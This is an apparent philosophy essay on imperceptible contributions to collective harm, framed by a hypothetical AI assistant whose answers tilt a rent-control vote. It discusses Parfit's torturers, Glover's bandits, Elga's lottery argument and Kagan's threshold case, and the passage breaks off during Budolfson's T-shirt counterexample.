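# When each AI answer is acceptable but the sum shifts opinion: imperceptible contributions to a collective harm

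## The puzzle: acceptable answers and a harmful sum

A collective harm is one that many acts produce together, although no single act seems to make a difference. The usual example is climate change, which, as the philosopher Julia Nefsky notes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, would be no milder with one fewer driver on the road. Philosophers have argued about such cases since at least the 1970s. In the best-known one, Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each add an undetectable amount to one victim's pain. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude create a newer kind of case. One system answers millions of people, and even if every answer is accurate, the answers may share a slight lean that moves public opinion.

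Suppose a state with three million voters holds a ballot on rent control, a law that limits how fast landlords may raise rents. In the weeks before the vote, a million voters each ask the same AI assistant one question about the measure. A tenant asks how high the limit would be. A retired couple who rent out their basement ask whether the law would cover them, and a student asks what happened in cities that tried it. Each gets an individually acceptable answer, meaning one that is accurate, relevant and not deceptive, and that a fair reviewer who saw only that answer would approve.

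The answers do tilt consistently in one direction. Many mention both the tenants who could afford to stay and the landlords who might stop renting out homes, but the landlords come first somewhat more often and get a slightly longer sentence. No reviewer could object to that in a single answer, since one group has to come first. On election day 49 percent vote for rent control, when 51 percent would have if the order had varied evenly.

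The ballot is fictional, but its margin is ordinary. Massachusetts had a real rent-control initiative heading for its 2026 ballot until the state's highest court ruled it unconstitutional in June, as Schofield and Ferland (2026) reported in *Tenants 'blindsided' by Supreme Judicial Court ruling on rent control measure*. A different housing question, on minimum lot sizes for single-family homes, did reach Massachusetts voters that November. It lost by 50.6 percent to 49.4, or 33,322 votes, according to *Massachusetts Voters Narrowly Reject Ballot Question 7* (2026), by the landlords' association MassLandlords. It would have passed if 16,662 of its opponents had voted for it instead.

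Voters would plausibly ask chatbots such questions. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 percent planned to get political information from chatbots. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, caucusai (2026) expected far more to encounter AI-written election material through Google searches. One Baltimore voter in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026) spent one hour on his research with Claude, compared with about 20 hours, by his estimate, for the previous election.

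A tilt can arise without anybody wanting it. The political scientist Yamil Velez cautioned in the same article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished from the New York Times, that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. The tools could likewise favour whichever side of a ballot campaign has published more. A chatbot may also flatter users by selecting material that reinforces the way they already lean, as Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI, warned in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). That would push tenants one way and landlords the other, but across a whole state the pushes may largely cancel.

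### Reading a two-point shift

A fall from 51 to 49 percent means that 60,000 voters in the example, about 4 percent of the measure's supporters, switch sides. Because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, the measure goes from two points ahead to two points behind. Only a third of the voters asked the assistant anything, so a two-point drop across the state requires a six-point drop among those who asked. If only 15 percent had asked, as in the poll, the drop among them would have to be about thirteen points, which is a large effect to expect from the order of sentences.

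Experimenters often ask people to rate their support on a scale from 0 to 100, then report the change in the average in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a move of 5 points.

We can convert one unit into the other with a few assumptions. If opinions follow a bell curve, people above the midpoint vote yes, and the group splits about evenly, then moving everybody by 0.15 standard deviations carries about six people in a hundred across the midpoint. That matches the drop among the askers in the example, and it takes a move of less than four points on the 0-to-100 scale. A voter who slid from 52 to 48 would probably not notice. Such a change is an imperceptible effect, meaning one too small for the person affected to notice, whether or not it is real.

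A researcher could detect the shift, though, by comparing people who read tilted answers with people who read untilted ones. With about 700 people in each group, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.15 standard deviations. The same chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 requires about 6,300 people in each group. Such a test detects only the average shift, so it can't show who moved. An average shift of four points could mean that every reader moved four points, or that one in ten moved forty and the rest didn't move.

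### The no-difference argument

Did anything wrong happen in the rent-control case? Here is a short argument that nothing did.

1. No single answer leaves its reader noticeably worse off.
2. An act is wrong only if it makes some person worse off.
3. So no answer is wrong.
4. The assistant did nothing but give these answers.
5. So nothing wrong happened.

Steps 1 to 3 are a version of the no-difference argument, which holds that an act is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off on its own, regardless of what many such acts do together. Adam Elga, in *Against the no-difference argument* (2023), states it for a "discomfort machine" that a thousand people can each turn up by one unit. Elga thinks the argument fails, but identifies the two premises it needs, that the act is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off and that any act with this guarantee is permissible. Steps 4 and 5 then extend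 the conclusion from one answer to all one million.

The word "noticeably" appears in step 1 but not in step 2, so the argument needs an extra premise that a change nobody can notice cannot make anybody worse off. Elga finds the same unstated principle in the machine case and points out that it is open to challenge.

Step 1 is also limited to readers, but the people with the most at stake in a rent-control vote may never have used the assistant. A tenant whose rent jumps next year because the measure failed is worse off, and she will notice. A defender of the argument can fix this by extending step 1 to everyone. The defender would then say that if any one answer were removed, the measure would still fail, by 59,998 votes instead of 60,000, and the tenant's rent would still go up.

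### Harm, wrong and directed wrong

Step 2 ties wrongness to making somebody worse off. To assess this claim, it helps to distinguish three ideas that ordinary speech runs together. An act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. An act is wrong if the person who did it ought not to have done it. A directed wrong is done to a particular person, who is then entitled to complain of it. In De Kenessey's (2019) example, someone who gleefully tramples a sandcastle that another person has carefully built does wrong and also wrongs the builder. As *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* explains, the person to whom the duty was owed is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. A bystander who disapproves of the trampling does not have that power.

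People are often harmed without being wronged. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives the example of a competitive examination. The winner gains from the others' loss and wasted effort, but society gives the losers no right against that kind of suffering unless the winner used "fraud or treachery, and force". Similarly, tenants who lose rent control because their neighbours considered the measure and voted no are worse off, but they have no complaint against the neighbours. So we can't conclude that anyone wronged the tenants just because the measure's failure hurt them.

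The reverse also happens. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, borrows a case from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While a homeowner is out, a stranger lets himself in with burglary keys that do not damage the lock. He naps in the owner's bed, wearing a hairnet and lint-free pajamas, and makes sure everything is clean. The owner is no worse off, but almost everyone agrees that the stranger has wronged him.

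### Three places to resist

One can argue that some answers do make a difference. This is easier to argue in the rent-control case than in the machine case, because votes come in whole numbers. If support ended two points lower, then at least 60,000 people voted no who would otherwise have voted yes, and each of them had read exactly one answer. Some answers must therefore have changed votes. It may still be true that no single answer changed the result, and Nefsky counts voting in a national election among the collective harm cases because one vote more or less leaves the winner the same.

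With the machine, the only thing to measure is how the victim feels. Elga lists many philosophers who still insist that some turn of the dial must make things worse. Their opponents answer that the proofs rely on disputed claims about vagueness, or about how far to trust people's reports of their own sensations. A fallback position is that one answer might tip a ballot, but the chance is too small to matter. Elga treats this as a separate argument, and it needs its own reply.

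Step 2 can also be challenged, and the stranger's nap already casts doubt on it. Healey discusses the injury hypothesis, the view that an act wrongs a person by going against some interest of hers, and argues that one can take interests seriously without accepting it. He sketches an alternative in which people's interests in privacy and autonomy give them good reason to reject any rule that lets others use their beds at will. They are therefore entitled to expect others to keep out, and anyone who violates that expectation wrongs them, even if the visit leaves them no worse off.

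An assistant's users might have a similar claim to even-handedness, and the companies have encouraged them to expect it. OpenAI referred NPR to a page where it says it will monitor its models for bias and keep ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral". Anthropic said in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that users should get "comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses". But each of the million answers, read on its own, arguably meets Anthropic's standard, so a user who wants to complain may find it hard to explain what was unbalanced about hers.

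We can also reject step 2 without finding a person whom the single answer wrongs. Parfit proposed that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks what makes an act part of that set, since someone whose act changes nothing can say it was not among the acts that did the harm.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose work Nefsky examines, answers that people who intend to do their part in a joint project share in the authorship of whatever it brings about. In his example of a picnic, one friend fetches the drinks while the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed, and the one who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener some response too. But she did nothing wrong, so being answerable for a result is not the same as having acted wrongly. Kutz also accepts that many collective harms, such as pollution from cars, involve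 no joint project. The million answers fit neither description well, because they were not part of a shared plan but, unlike the actions of a million drivers, they all have the same source.

Finally, one can accept that no single answer is wrong but reject step 5, which follows only if a set of permissible acts must itself be permissible. A teacher, for example, may call on any pupil first. If she calls on a boy first every morning for a year, she has treated the girls unfairly, even though no single morning's choice was unfair. Most people will find this convincing in the teacher's case, because she made all the choices herself and could have noticed the pattern.

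For the assistant, the nearest equivalent is the answering policy, meaning the training, instruction or rule that produces a whole set of answers. Step 4 leaves it out. Defenders of the argument will say that the policy adds nothing, because a policy of giving acceptable answers is no more objectionable than the answers themselves. Critics will say that the policy caused the tilt and that its makers could have chosen a different one.

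### Many hands

Blaming the policy is also difficult, because a policy of this kind has many authors. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed a little. The name goes back to Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to government decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thinks that the usual responses, which appeal to the hierarchy or to the organisation as a collective, distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to judge each person's own part by causal and volitional criteria, which are roughly whether her conduct helped to bring the outcome about and whether she acted freely and knowingly.

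Those criteria excuse nearly everyone in the rent-control case. An engineer chose which web pages went into the training data. Contract workers rated sample answers and slightly preferred those that opened with a cost. A campaign group posted plenty of clear, bulleted text against the measure. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that strategists have begun to do this with chatbots in mind. Only the campaigners wanted to move votes, and persuading voters is what campaigns are for. Each of the others could say that the answers would have leaned much the same way without her, which is the no-difference argument applied to people. Each could also say that she did not know, but that excuses her only if she had no duty to check. Checking would have meant comparing several thousand answers side by side, and no one had been assigned to do that.

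## Parfit's harmless torturers

Everyone who contributed to the rent-control answers could say that her own part made no difference. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, described bandits who use a similar excuse. A hundred armed, hungry bandits descend on a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. They plan to do it again a week later, but they have begun to feel moral doubts. One bandit argues that each bowl holds a hundred beans, and the pleasure of eating a single bean is too small to notice. So the bandits tie up the villagers, each takes one bean from every bowl, and they leave "pleased to have done no harm".

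The villagers end up as hungry as they were the week before. Each has still lost a hundred beans and each bandit has still eaten a hundred, but every bandit's meal now comes from a hundred bowls instead of one. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice is still greater than zero. Under his principle of divisibility, if it takes a hundred acts like mine to make a detectable difference, I have caused a hundredth of the detectable harm. A bandit who takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people has therefore done as much harm as one who takes a whole lunch.

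Glover is less sure about a tiny effect that never combines with others. Suppose that during a power shortage the authorities ask everyone to save electricity, and only one person in the country leaves a heater on. The shortage might last a hundredth of a second longer, and nobody suffers. Glover leans towards counting this as no harm, although the same act would be harmful if thousands of others did it too. He thinks this is odd only if one assumes that the value of an act never depends on what other people do.

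Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, finds Glover's support for divisibility weak, because Glover only points to the unpalatable results of denying it. The bandit example may also make the principle look better than it is, because the bandits are stealing, and theft is wrong whether or not the owner can notice the difference.

### A thousand torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used pain instead of beans, so his example involves no theft. In his first case, the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and every victim is already in mild pain when the day begins. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference that any one turn makes, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, allows ten seconds for each turn, so the whole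 process takes just under three hours.

In the second version of the case, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. When all the torturers have pressed, every switch has turned a thousand times and every victim is in the same severe pain as before. The total is still a million turns, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. In a talk near the end of his life, Parfit gave the torturers a motive much like the bandits'. They have moral doubts, and one of them suggests connecting the machines this way to put the doubts to rest.

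Parfit takes it as obvious that these Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days. It is harder to say why, so he uses another variant to separate the possible explanations. One morning, only one torturer turns up for work. Every victim is already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as bad as it would be after five hundred turns. The Single Torturer presses his button, which affects each victim as the five hundred and first turn would. He knows that no victim will notice and that nobody else will add to the pain. Parfit is inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, and he does not find their view implausible. Glover's lone heater user is in a similar position.

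One difficulty with all these cases is that we blame torturers just for being torturers. Parfit (1988) tried to remove this distraction in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished, unpublished draft. He replaced the Single Torturer with a torturer's innocent nephew, whose uncle offers him a turn on the machine. He also described the Harmless Polluters, drivers in a city like Los Angeles who each fail to repair the purifier on their exhaust. Many people suffer from the dirty air, but no single driver makes a perceptible difference to anyone. Like people who build a chatbot, the polluters don't want anybody to suffer, so they are a much closer comparison than the torturers.

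### Mistakes in moral mathematics

Parfit thinks that people excuse such acts because they add up effects badly, and his chapter lists five "mistakes in moral mathematics". The first is to credit each person with an equal share of whatever a group brings about. Suppose that four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If shares were what counted, she should join, because her share would be twenty lives. But the four can save the miners without her, and if she joins them, the ten will die. Parfit says that she should compare what would happen if she joined with what would happen if she went elsewhere. Both methods give the same result for Glover's bandits, because each bean a bandit takes leaves one fewer in the bowl.

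The second mistake is to suppose that only an act's own effects can make it right or wrong. In Parfit's example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes him worse off, since the other's bullet would have killed him anyway. If only the effects of each single act mattered, neither gunman would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answers that they killed him together, and he uses the case to support his proposal that an act can be wrong because of the set of acts it belongs to.

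Parfit then has to say who is in the set. The man would have lived if neither gunman had fired. He would also have lived if the gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Fred Astaire did not help to kill him. So Parfit counts only the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently. This rule correctly picks out the two gunmen, but Parfit admits that there may be no single smallest group. For example, if five people stand on the platform when four would be enough to save the miners, the miners die if any two of the five step off, and there are ten such pairs.

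In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Petersson traces Parfit's position mainly to intuitions about harms with more causes than they need, as in the case of the two bullets. Each act in that case is connected to a particular harmful event by more than the marginal difference it makes, since both bullets hit the man. If this kind of causal contact is enough to make someone a member of the group that does the harm, each torturer is a member once his button sends current through a machine, whatever the victim feels.

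The third mistake is to ignore tiny chances of large effects, such as the chance that one vote will decide an election. The fourth is to ignore very small effects on very many people, and the fifth is to ignore effects on very many people that are too small for each to perceive. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus may delay a thousand others by two seconds each. That adds up to more than half an hour of other people's time, though most of us would think the delay trivial.

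To show that even imperceptible effects matter, Parfit turns the torture case into a rescue. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert with intense thirst, and a thousand altruists each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, an amount he cannot notice once he has a tenth of a pint. The altruists should clearly keep pouring. But if imperceptible effects can never be a reason to act, then after the first hundred pints, the effects of adding another give no one a reason to add it.

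If one altruist had stayed at home, each man would have had slightly less water, and none would have gone without. So it does not help to say that each altruist gives one man a whole pint.

### Pain that worsens unnoticed

Parfit first defends the view that the torturers act wrongly by arguing that each of them makes every victim's pain worse, by an amount too small to notice. Many people think this is impossible, because pain seems to be nothing more than the way it feels. Parfit uses the case of the wounded men to argue that it is possible. If pain cannot change unnoticed, then a man's thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, since he cannot tell the difference. The same holds for each pint added, so his thirst is at least as bad with 1,000 pints as with 100.

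Suppose also that "at least as bad as" is transitive, so that if A is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C. It follows that a man who drinks a whole pint suffers at least as much as he would have if he had drunk a tenth of a pint. This is absurd, so one of the two assumptions is false.

Parfit gives up the first. He thinks that a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop. People can be slightly wrong about how strong their own desires are. In his late talk he described a psychologist who asks a volunteer every five seconds whether a pain has got worse. The volunteer might say no each time and still be in much worse pain after a few minutes. Parfit compared this with the hour hand of a clock, which moves although nobody can see it moving.

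If he is right, the arithmetic is easy. In the simplest version, every turn of the switch adds the same amount, a thousandth of a victim's extra pain that day. A Harmless Torturer adds a thousandth to each of a thousand victims, so he causes as much pain in total as he used to inflict on one. If later turns hurt more than earlier ones, as they might in practice, then according to the 1988 draft we should count the pain that his own turns add, not an average.

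This defence requires that people can be wrong about their own pain, which not all critics accept. Spiekermann thinks a victim could truthfully say both that this moment feels just like the last one and that he is now in pain, when a moment ago he would have said he was not. On this view he has made no mistake, because "feels the same as" is not transitive. In the same way, a row of colour patches can run from green to orange although no one can tell any two neighbours apart. Parfit's fallback is that if "at least as bad as" is not transitive either, then acts that individually make nobody's pain worse can still make it worse together, and we need some way to condemn them.

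The defence also requires that small harms to different people add up. The philosopher Jeff McMahan told Edmonds that Parfit's solution is "not uncontentious", and Edmonds asks whether someone who turns the dial from zero to a thousand on one victim really does nothing worse than someone who turns it from zero to one on a thousand victims. Edmonds also mentions an engineer who is trapped under a transmitter during the World Cup and suffering repeated electric shocks. Most people would rescue him even if this interrupted the broadcast for half an hour, however many billions were watching.

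Parfit has a good reply about the thousand torturers. Their victims end up in the same severe pain under either arrangement, so nobody has to weigh many slight discomforts against one agony. He gave a similar example with benefits in the late talk. A million people can each give one stranger an extra year of life, or give each of a million strangers an extra minute. If everyone chooses the minute, each stranger gets a million minutes, which is nearly two years, even though giving the year sounds far better.

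The reply depends on many others doing the same, so it doesn't apply to the Single Torturer, whose victims each get only one turn of the switch. Parfit's first defence commits him to condemning the Single Torturer, who presses the same button with the same effect. Someone who thinks this man does nothing wrong cannot explain why the thousand Harmless Torturers act wrongly by adding up the pain each of them causes.

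### What the torturers do together

The other defence avoids this problem, because it works even if no single torturer harms anyone. In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit sets out when belonging to a group makes an act wrong. Slightly simplified, each member of a group acts wrongly by doing something if:

1. the outcome is worse when people suffer more;
2. every member of the group is able to do this thing;
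3. other people will suffer if enough members do it;
4. those people will suffer most if all the members do it;
5. each member knows these facts and believes that enough of the others will do it.

The thousand torturers seem to meet all five conditions, but the Single Torturer does not, because he knows that nobody is joining him. So people who disagree about the Single Torturer can still agree about the thousand, and in 1984 Parfit recommended this defence as the less controversial one.

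The fourth condition can fail. Suppose 999 torturers press their buttons and one goes home. If pain cannot become imperceptibly less bad, the victims suffer exactly as much as they would have if he had stayed, so it is not true that they suffer most when everyone takes part. Parfit noticed this and said that a complicated qualification would deal with it, but he did not say what the qualification was. Spiekermann reports that Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka both objected to the inconsistency. In 1986, in response to Gruzalski, Parfit withdrew the corresponding principle about benefits, which he had used for the water cart.

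Two years later he gave up the whole defence. The 1988 draft opens with the admission that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that we never need to appeal to what groups do, because groups make no decisions beyond those of their members and only individuals can deserve blame. He also thought that the appeal to groups implicitly relies on the effects of single acts. To say who is in the group, we have to leave out people whose acts do nothing and count only those whose acts have real but imperceptible effects. He still thought the idea had a practical use, since a driver who cannot take her own exhaust seriously may find it easier to remember that she belongs to a group that is doing great harm.

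Parfit's argument about the nephew supports the same change of mind. The machines are half primed, as they would be on an ordinary day after half the torturers had pressed their buttons. The uncle says that lightning did it and that nobody else is at work. The nephew is acting alone if this is true, but with other people if the uncle is lying. The victims feel the same in either case, and Parfit could not see how the moral objection to pressing the button could depend on whether lightning or other torturers had primed the machines.

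Spiekermann thinks it can. He imagines Bob, who pours a pint of water from a dyke into a catastrophic flood below. Nature has fixed the rest of the flood, the pint makes no perceptible difference, and Spiekermann does not think Bob does wrong. The torturers' case differs because people choose the other contributions. Suppose a victim can always feel two extra turns but never one. Then each torturer belongs to many pairs who could together make a noticeable difference. If the other member of a pair might or might not press, pressing adds to the harm the two can expect to do. Spiekermann offers this only as a sketch and accepts that it stretches the ordinary idea of an act's consequences.

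Parfit later moved away from his 1988 view. In the late talk he still thought it important that one can appeal to the effects of each act, but he defended what he called the many-acts view because it is less counterintuitive. Most people find it hard to believe that a torturer does serious wrong by causing pain too slight for anyone to feel, but much easier to believe that a thousand torturers do serious wrong together.

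### Risk instead of pain

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees with Parfit that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but thinks he explains this badly. His torturers know exactly what the others are doing, whereas real polluters usually do not and can always say that the other contributions needed to cause harm never happened. In her example, about 400,000 men were near nuclear weapons tests between 1951 and 1962. When servicemen blamed their illnesses on the fallout, the United States government denied that the many further exposures needed to cause illness had taken place. When she wrote, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men.

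She also thinks Parfit's account undermines itself. If a victim can be mistaken about his own pain, it is unclear how anyone could check whether "at least as bad as" is transitive when people apply it to pain.

Her alternative is to count an increase in risk as a harm. Engineers estimate that one rad, a unit of radiation dose, causes about 0.0002 cancers. This figure applies to a single exposure, regardless of which group the exposure belongs to. Similarly, a turn of the switch that the victim cannot feel may still bring him closer to the point where the next turn hurts, and a torturer who raises that risk has harmed him. A sufficiently sensitive instrument would detect most such effects, even if nobody feels them.

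Shrader-Frechette expected Parfit to object, as he had in discussion with her, that anyone who denies imperceptible changes in pain must also give up transitivity. She replies that this matters little, because transitivity is in doubt only for words like "red" and "painful", which we apply without comparing things to a standard sample. Measurable quantities like cell damage raise no such doubt.

Her proposal suits radiation better than it suits the torturers. Spiekermann, who likes the idea of relying on instruments, asks what to say about the last torturer when the other 999 have already pressed. His press raises the voltage, but no one will press after him, so it cannot make a later pain more likely. The proposal also assumes that there is a threshold to bring someone closer to, which people deny if they think that no single press ever makes the pain worse.

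### Elga's lottery

Elga's argument against the no-difference argument does not depend on settling that dispute. His discomfort machine has levels from 0, which causes no discomfort, to 1,000, which is horrible, and the victim cannot tell neighbouring levels apart. Behind the argument's two premises stand claims that Elga calls No Threshold and Permissible. No Threshold says that no level is worse than the one just below it. Permissible says that when only one person's well-being is at stake, and an act will leave her no worse off whatever the circumstances turn out to be, the act is permissible. Elga shows that the two claims cannot both be true if we accept three modest premises:

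- **Harm:** if I may permissibly give a victim one prospect instead of another, then the one I give her is not the worse of the two.
- **Worsen:** if I replace a chance of one outcome with an equal chance of a much worse outcome, and leave all her other chances alone, I make her prospect worse.
- **Endpoints:** level 1,000 is much worse than level 0.

Suppose a drum holds a thousand tickets, numbered 0 to 999. Someone will draw a ticket at random and set the machine to that level. Before the draw, you can press a button that raises whatever level is drawn by one. The proof takes four steps.

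1. If the ticket says 0, pressing gives the victim level 1 instead of level 0. If it says 1, she gets level 2 instead of level 1, and so on up to 999. By No Threshold she is no worse off in any of these cases, so by Permissible you may press.
2. By Harm, it follows that the draw is no worse for her with the button pressed than without.
3. Now look at her chances. Without the button she has one chance in a thousand of each level from 0 to 999. With it she has one chance in a thousand of each level from 1 to 1,000. Her chances of levels 1 to 999 are the same, and the only change is that a chance of no discomfort has become an equal chance of horrible discomfort. By Worsen and Endpoints, this is worse for her.
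4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. So if Permissible is true, No Threshold is false.

Elga writes step 3 as L[Z1, Z2, …, Z1000] ≺ L[Z0, Z1, …, Z999], where L is a fair lottery, Z followed by a number is a zap at that level, and ≺ means "is worse than".

A defender could keep both claims by denying a premise. She might reject Worsen and insist that all that matters is whether the victim is worse off on each possible ticket. Elga supports Worsen with a different pair of tickets, one with a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars and the other with the same chance of a year of extreme discomfort. Nobody would swap the chance of money for the chance of discomfort, and adding the same extra prizes to both tickets would not change that preference, even if the extra prizes were hard to rank against each other. It is hard to see why the victim should think differently about her own lottery.

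Elga's proof does not show which of the two claims is false. If No Threshold is false, the levels cannot all be free of harm. This partly supports Parfit's first defence, but it does not follow that every turn adds a little pain. If Permissible is false, an act may be wrong even though it is certain not to make the victim worse off, so the second defence remains possible. The proof rules out one excuse for the torturers but does not establish that any of them acted wrongly.

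### From pain to opinion

To compare the torturers with the assistant in the rent-control case, we can count each answer as one turn of a switch. Each of the million askers got only one answer, and in the simplest version it moved her opinion by less than she could notice. To the readers, this looks less like the thousand torturers than like the Single Torturer, who gives each victim only one turn. But the people who excuse him do so because he knows that his effects will never add up to anything perceptible. The assistant's answers do add up to a perceptible effect, which appears in the vote count rather than in any one reader's mind.

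Parfit distinguishes harm that nobody can feel from harm with a hidden cause, such as a cancer that someone gets years after an unnoticed dose of radiation. The tenant whose rent goes up suffers the second kind, since she can perceive the result. She can say that she is worse off without relying on Parfit's disputed claim about imperceptible pain, but she still has to connect her loss to the AI's answers.

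Parfit's test for group membership is awkward to apply here. The measure lost by 60,000 votes, so it would have passed if any 30,001 of the voters who switched had kept to their original view. As with the five people on the platform, there is no single smallest group. If exactly 60,000 answers changed a vote, the other 940,000 are in Fred Astaire's position, and no one can tell which ones they are. Shrader-Frechette's approach is easier to apply. An answer can raise the chance that its reader votes no, and experimenters can estimate by how much without identifying the readers who switched.

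Every extra bit of pain is bad for the victim who feels it, but a reader who moves from 52 to 48 on a scale of support for rent control has not obviously lost anything. She may have gained if the answer told her something true that she had not considered. Parfit's first defence relies on adding up small harms to individuals, so it applies here only if we can show that the shift itself was bad for the readers.

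His second defence starts from the condition that the outcome is worse when people suffer more. The ballot has no equivalent condition that both sides would accept. Some tenants lose when the measure fails, some landlords gain, and the voters disagree about whether the state as a whole is better off. Elga's Permissible does not settle that disagreement, because it applies only when a single person's well-being is at stake.

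The torturers can also avoid doing harm simply by not pressing the button. An assistant that answers a question has no such obvious option, because it has to mention something first. It can vary the order, but that is a choice about how to answer, which differs from the torturers' choice of whether to hurt people.

In his draft, Parfit suggests correcting our feelings about thinly spread effects by imagining the same total effect concentrated on a few people. He thought the torturers' two arrangements were equally wrong, even if new recruits who accepted the second would have refused the first. In the assistant's case, we could imagine that 940,000 readers get balanced answers and the other 60,000 each get a fiercely one-sided answer, strong enough to change their votes. Most people would object to this much more than to a slight tilt in everyone's answers. That may not be a failure of imagination,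 because unlike redistributing the same pain, concentrating the tilt makes some acceptable answers unacceptable.

The engineers and raters also differ from the torturers in what they knew, though this difference may not last. Parfit's fifth condition requires that each member of the group knows what the acts will do together. The torturers know this, but the engineers and raters did not. If a company compares 700 readers of the tilted answers with 700 readers of untilted ones and finds a shift of 0.15 standard deviations, it can no longer claim ignorance of how far its answers were moving people, though it could still claim that moving them did no harm.

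## Buying one chicken: does a single contribution make a difference?

Parfit thought it a mistake to ignore tiny chances of large effects. The philosopher Shelly Kagan based his reply to the no-difference argument on this idea in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He writes for consequentialists, who judge an act only by how its results compare with what would have happened otherwise. They object to overfishing and pollution because the results are bad, so they face a problem if the results would have been just as bad with one fewer fisherman or factory.

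Kagan's main example is a shopper who buys one factory-farmed chicken. He assumes that the bird suffered more than the shopper will enjoy eating it. But the bird on the counter is already dead, and the butcher does not count closely enough to notice one sale, so it seems that no chicken will be better off if the shopper buys lentils instead.

### One chance in twenty-five

The butcher has to track sales to know how much to order. Suppose chickens come in crates of 25 and he orders another crate each time he has sold 25. Kagan imagines a light over the counter that is green most of the time, turns yellow after 24 sales and flashes red at the next one. Buying a chicken while the light is green changes nothing, but the person who buys one when it is yellow causes another 25 to be factory farmed and slaughtered. This is a threshold case, in which most contributions change nothing and a few set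 off a large change.

Real counters have no such light. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. To find the expected effect of her purchase, we multiply the size of each possible effect by its probability and add up the results:

(1/25 × 25 birds) + (24/25 × 0 birds) = 1 bird

That is the same as if the butcher called the farm after every sale. Kagan concludes that the shopper should not buy the chicken, because one bird's suffering outweighs the pleasure of one meal.

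The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect of buying one chicken. If every Tth sale triggers an order for T birds, the expected effect of a sale is 1/T × T, or one bird. With a larger crate, such as one of 144, the shopper is less likely to trigger an order, but the order is larger in proportion. More generally, suppose that n acts together cause a harm of size B, that one of them triggers it, and that nobody knows which. Each act then has an expected harm of B/n. If the acts also bring a total benefit of g, spread evenly, each brings g/n. So if the acts together do more harm than good (B > g), each act also does more harm than good in expectation (B/n > g/n).

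B/n is also each person's equal share of the harm, and Parfit rejected equal shares. Kagan rejects them too, because a person's share doesn't show what their act changed. His B/n is an average over the possible outcomes, given what the person knows. Better information can raise this average or reduce it to zero, but it doesn't change the person's share.

Kagan then corrects his own story, because a shopper's place in the queue does not matter. Suppose 67 people buy a chicken today, so the butcher orders two crates. If any one of them had stayed at home, he would have sold 66 and still ordered two. This is true even of the fiftieth customer, who made the light flash red, because the next customer would have done it in her place. But if exactly 50 people buy, he would have ordered one crate fewer had any one of them stayed at home. A purchase therefore makes a difference only when the day's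 total is an exact multiple of 25. A shopper with no idea of the total should treat all 25 possible remainders as equally likely, so her chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25.

The arithmetic holds only if the size of an order roughly matches the number of sales that triggers it. Kagan thinks a butcher has every reason to match them, since otherwise he would run out of chickens or end up with rotting ones. The shopper must also have no special information about the total. Kagan imagines that someone proves to her that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, in which case her purchase would have an expected effect of zero. He accepts that a consequentialist would then have no objection to her buying the chicken, unless it encouraged other people to eat chicken.

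### Buffers

Some critics think that ordinary shoppers are in much the same position as the one who gets the call. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, attacks the claim that the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all such acts. He attributes this claim to Kagan, Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross. In Norcross's version, each American eats 25 chickens a year, and the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 people give up chicken. One person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year. The expected effect is 25 birds a year, the number she used to eat.

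In Budolfson's counterexample, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. The 18,001st sale would therefore add 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, the chance of exactly 18,001 sales would have to be 1 in 5,000, but anyone who knows Richard's business knows that it is far lower.

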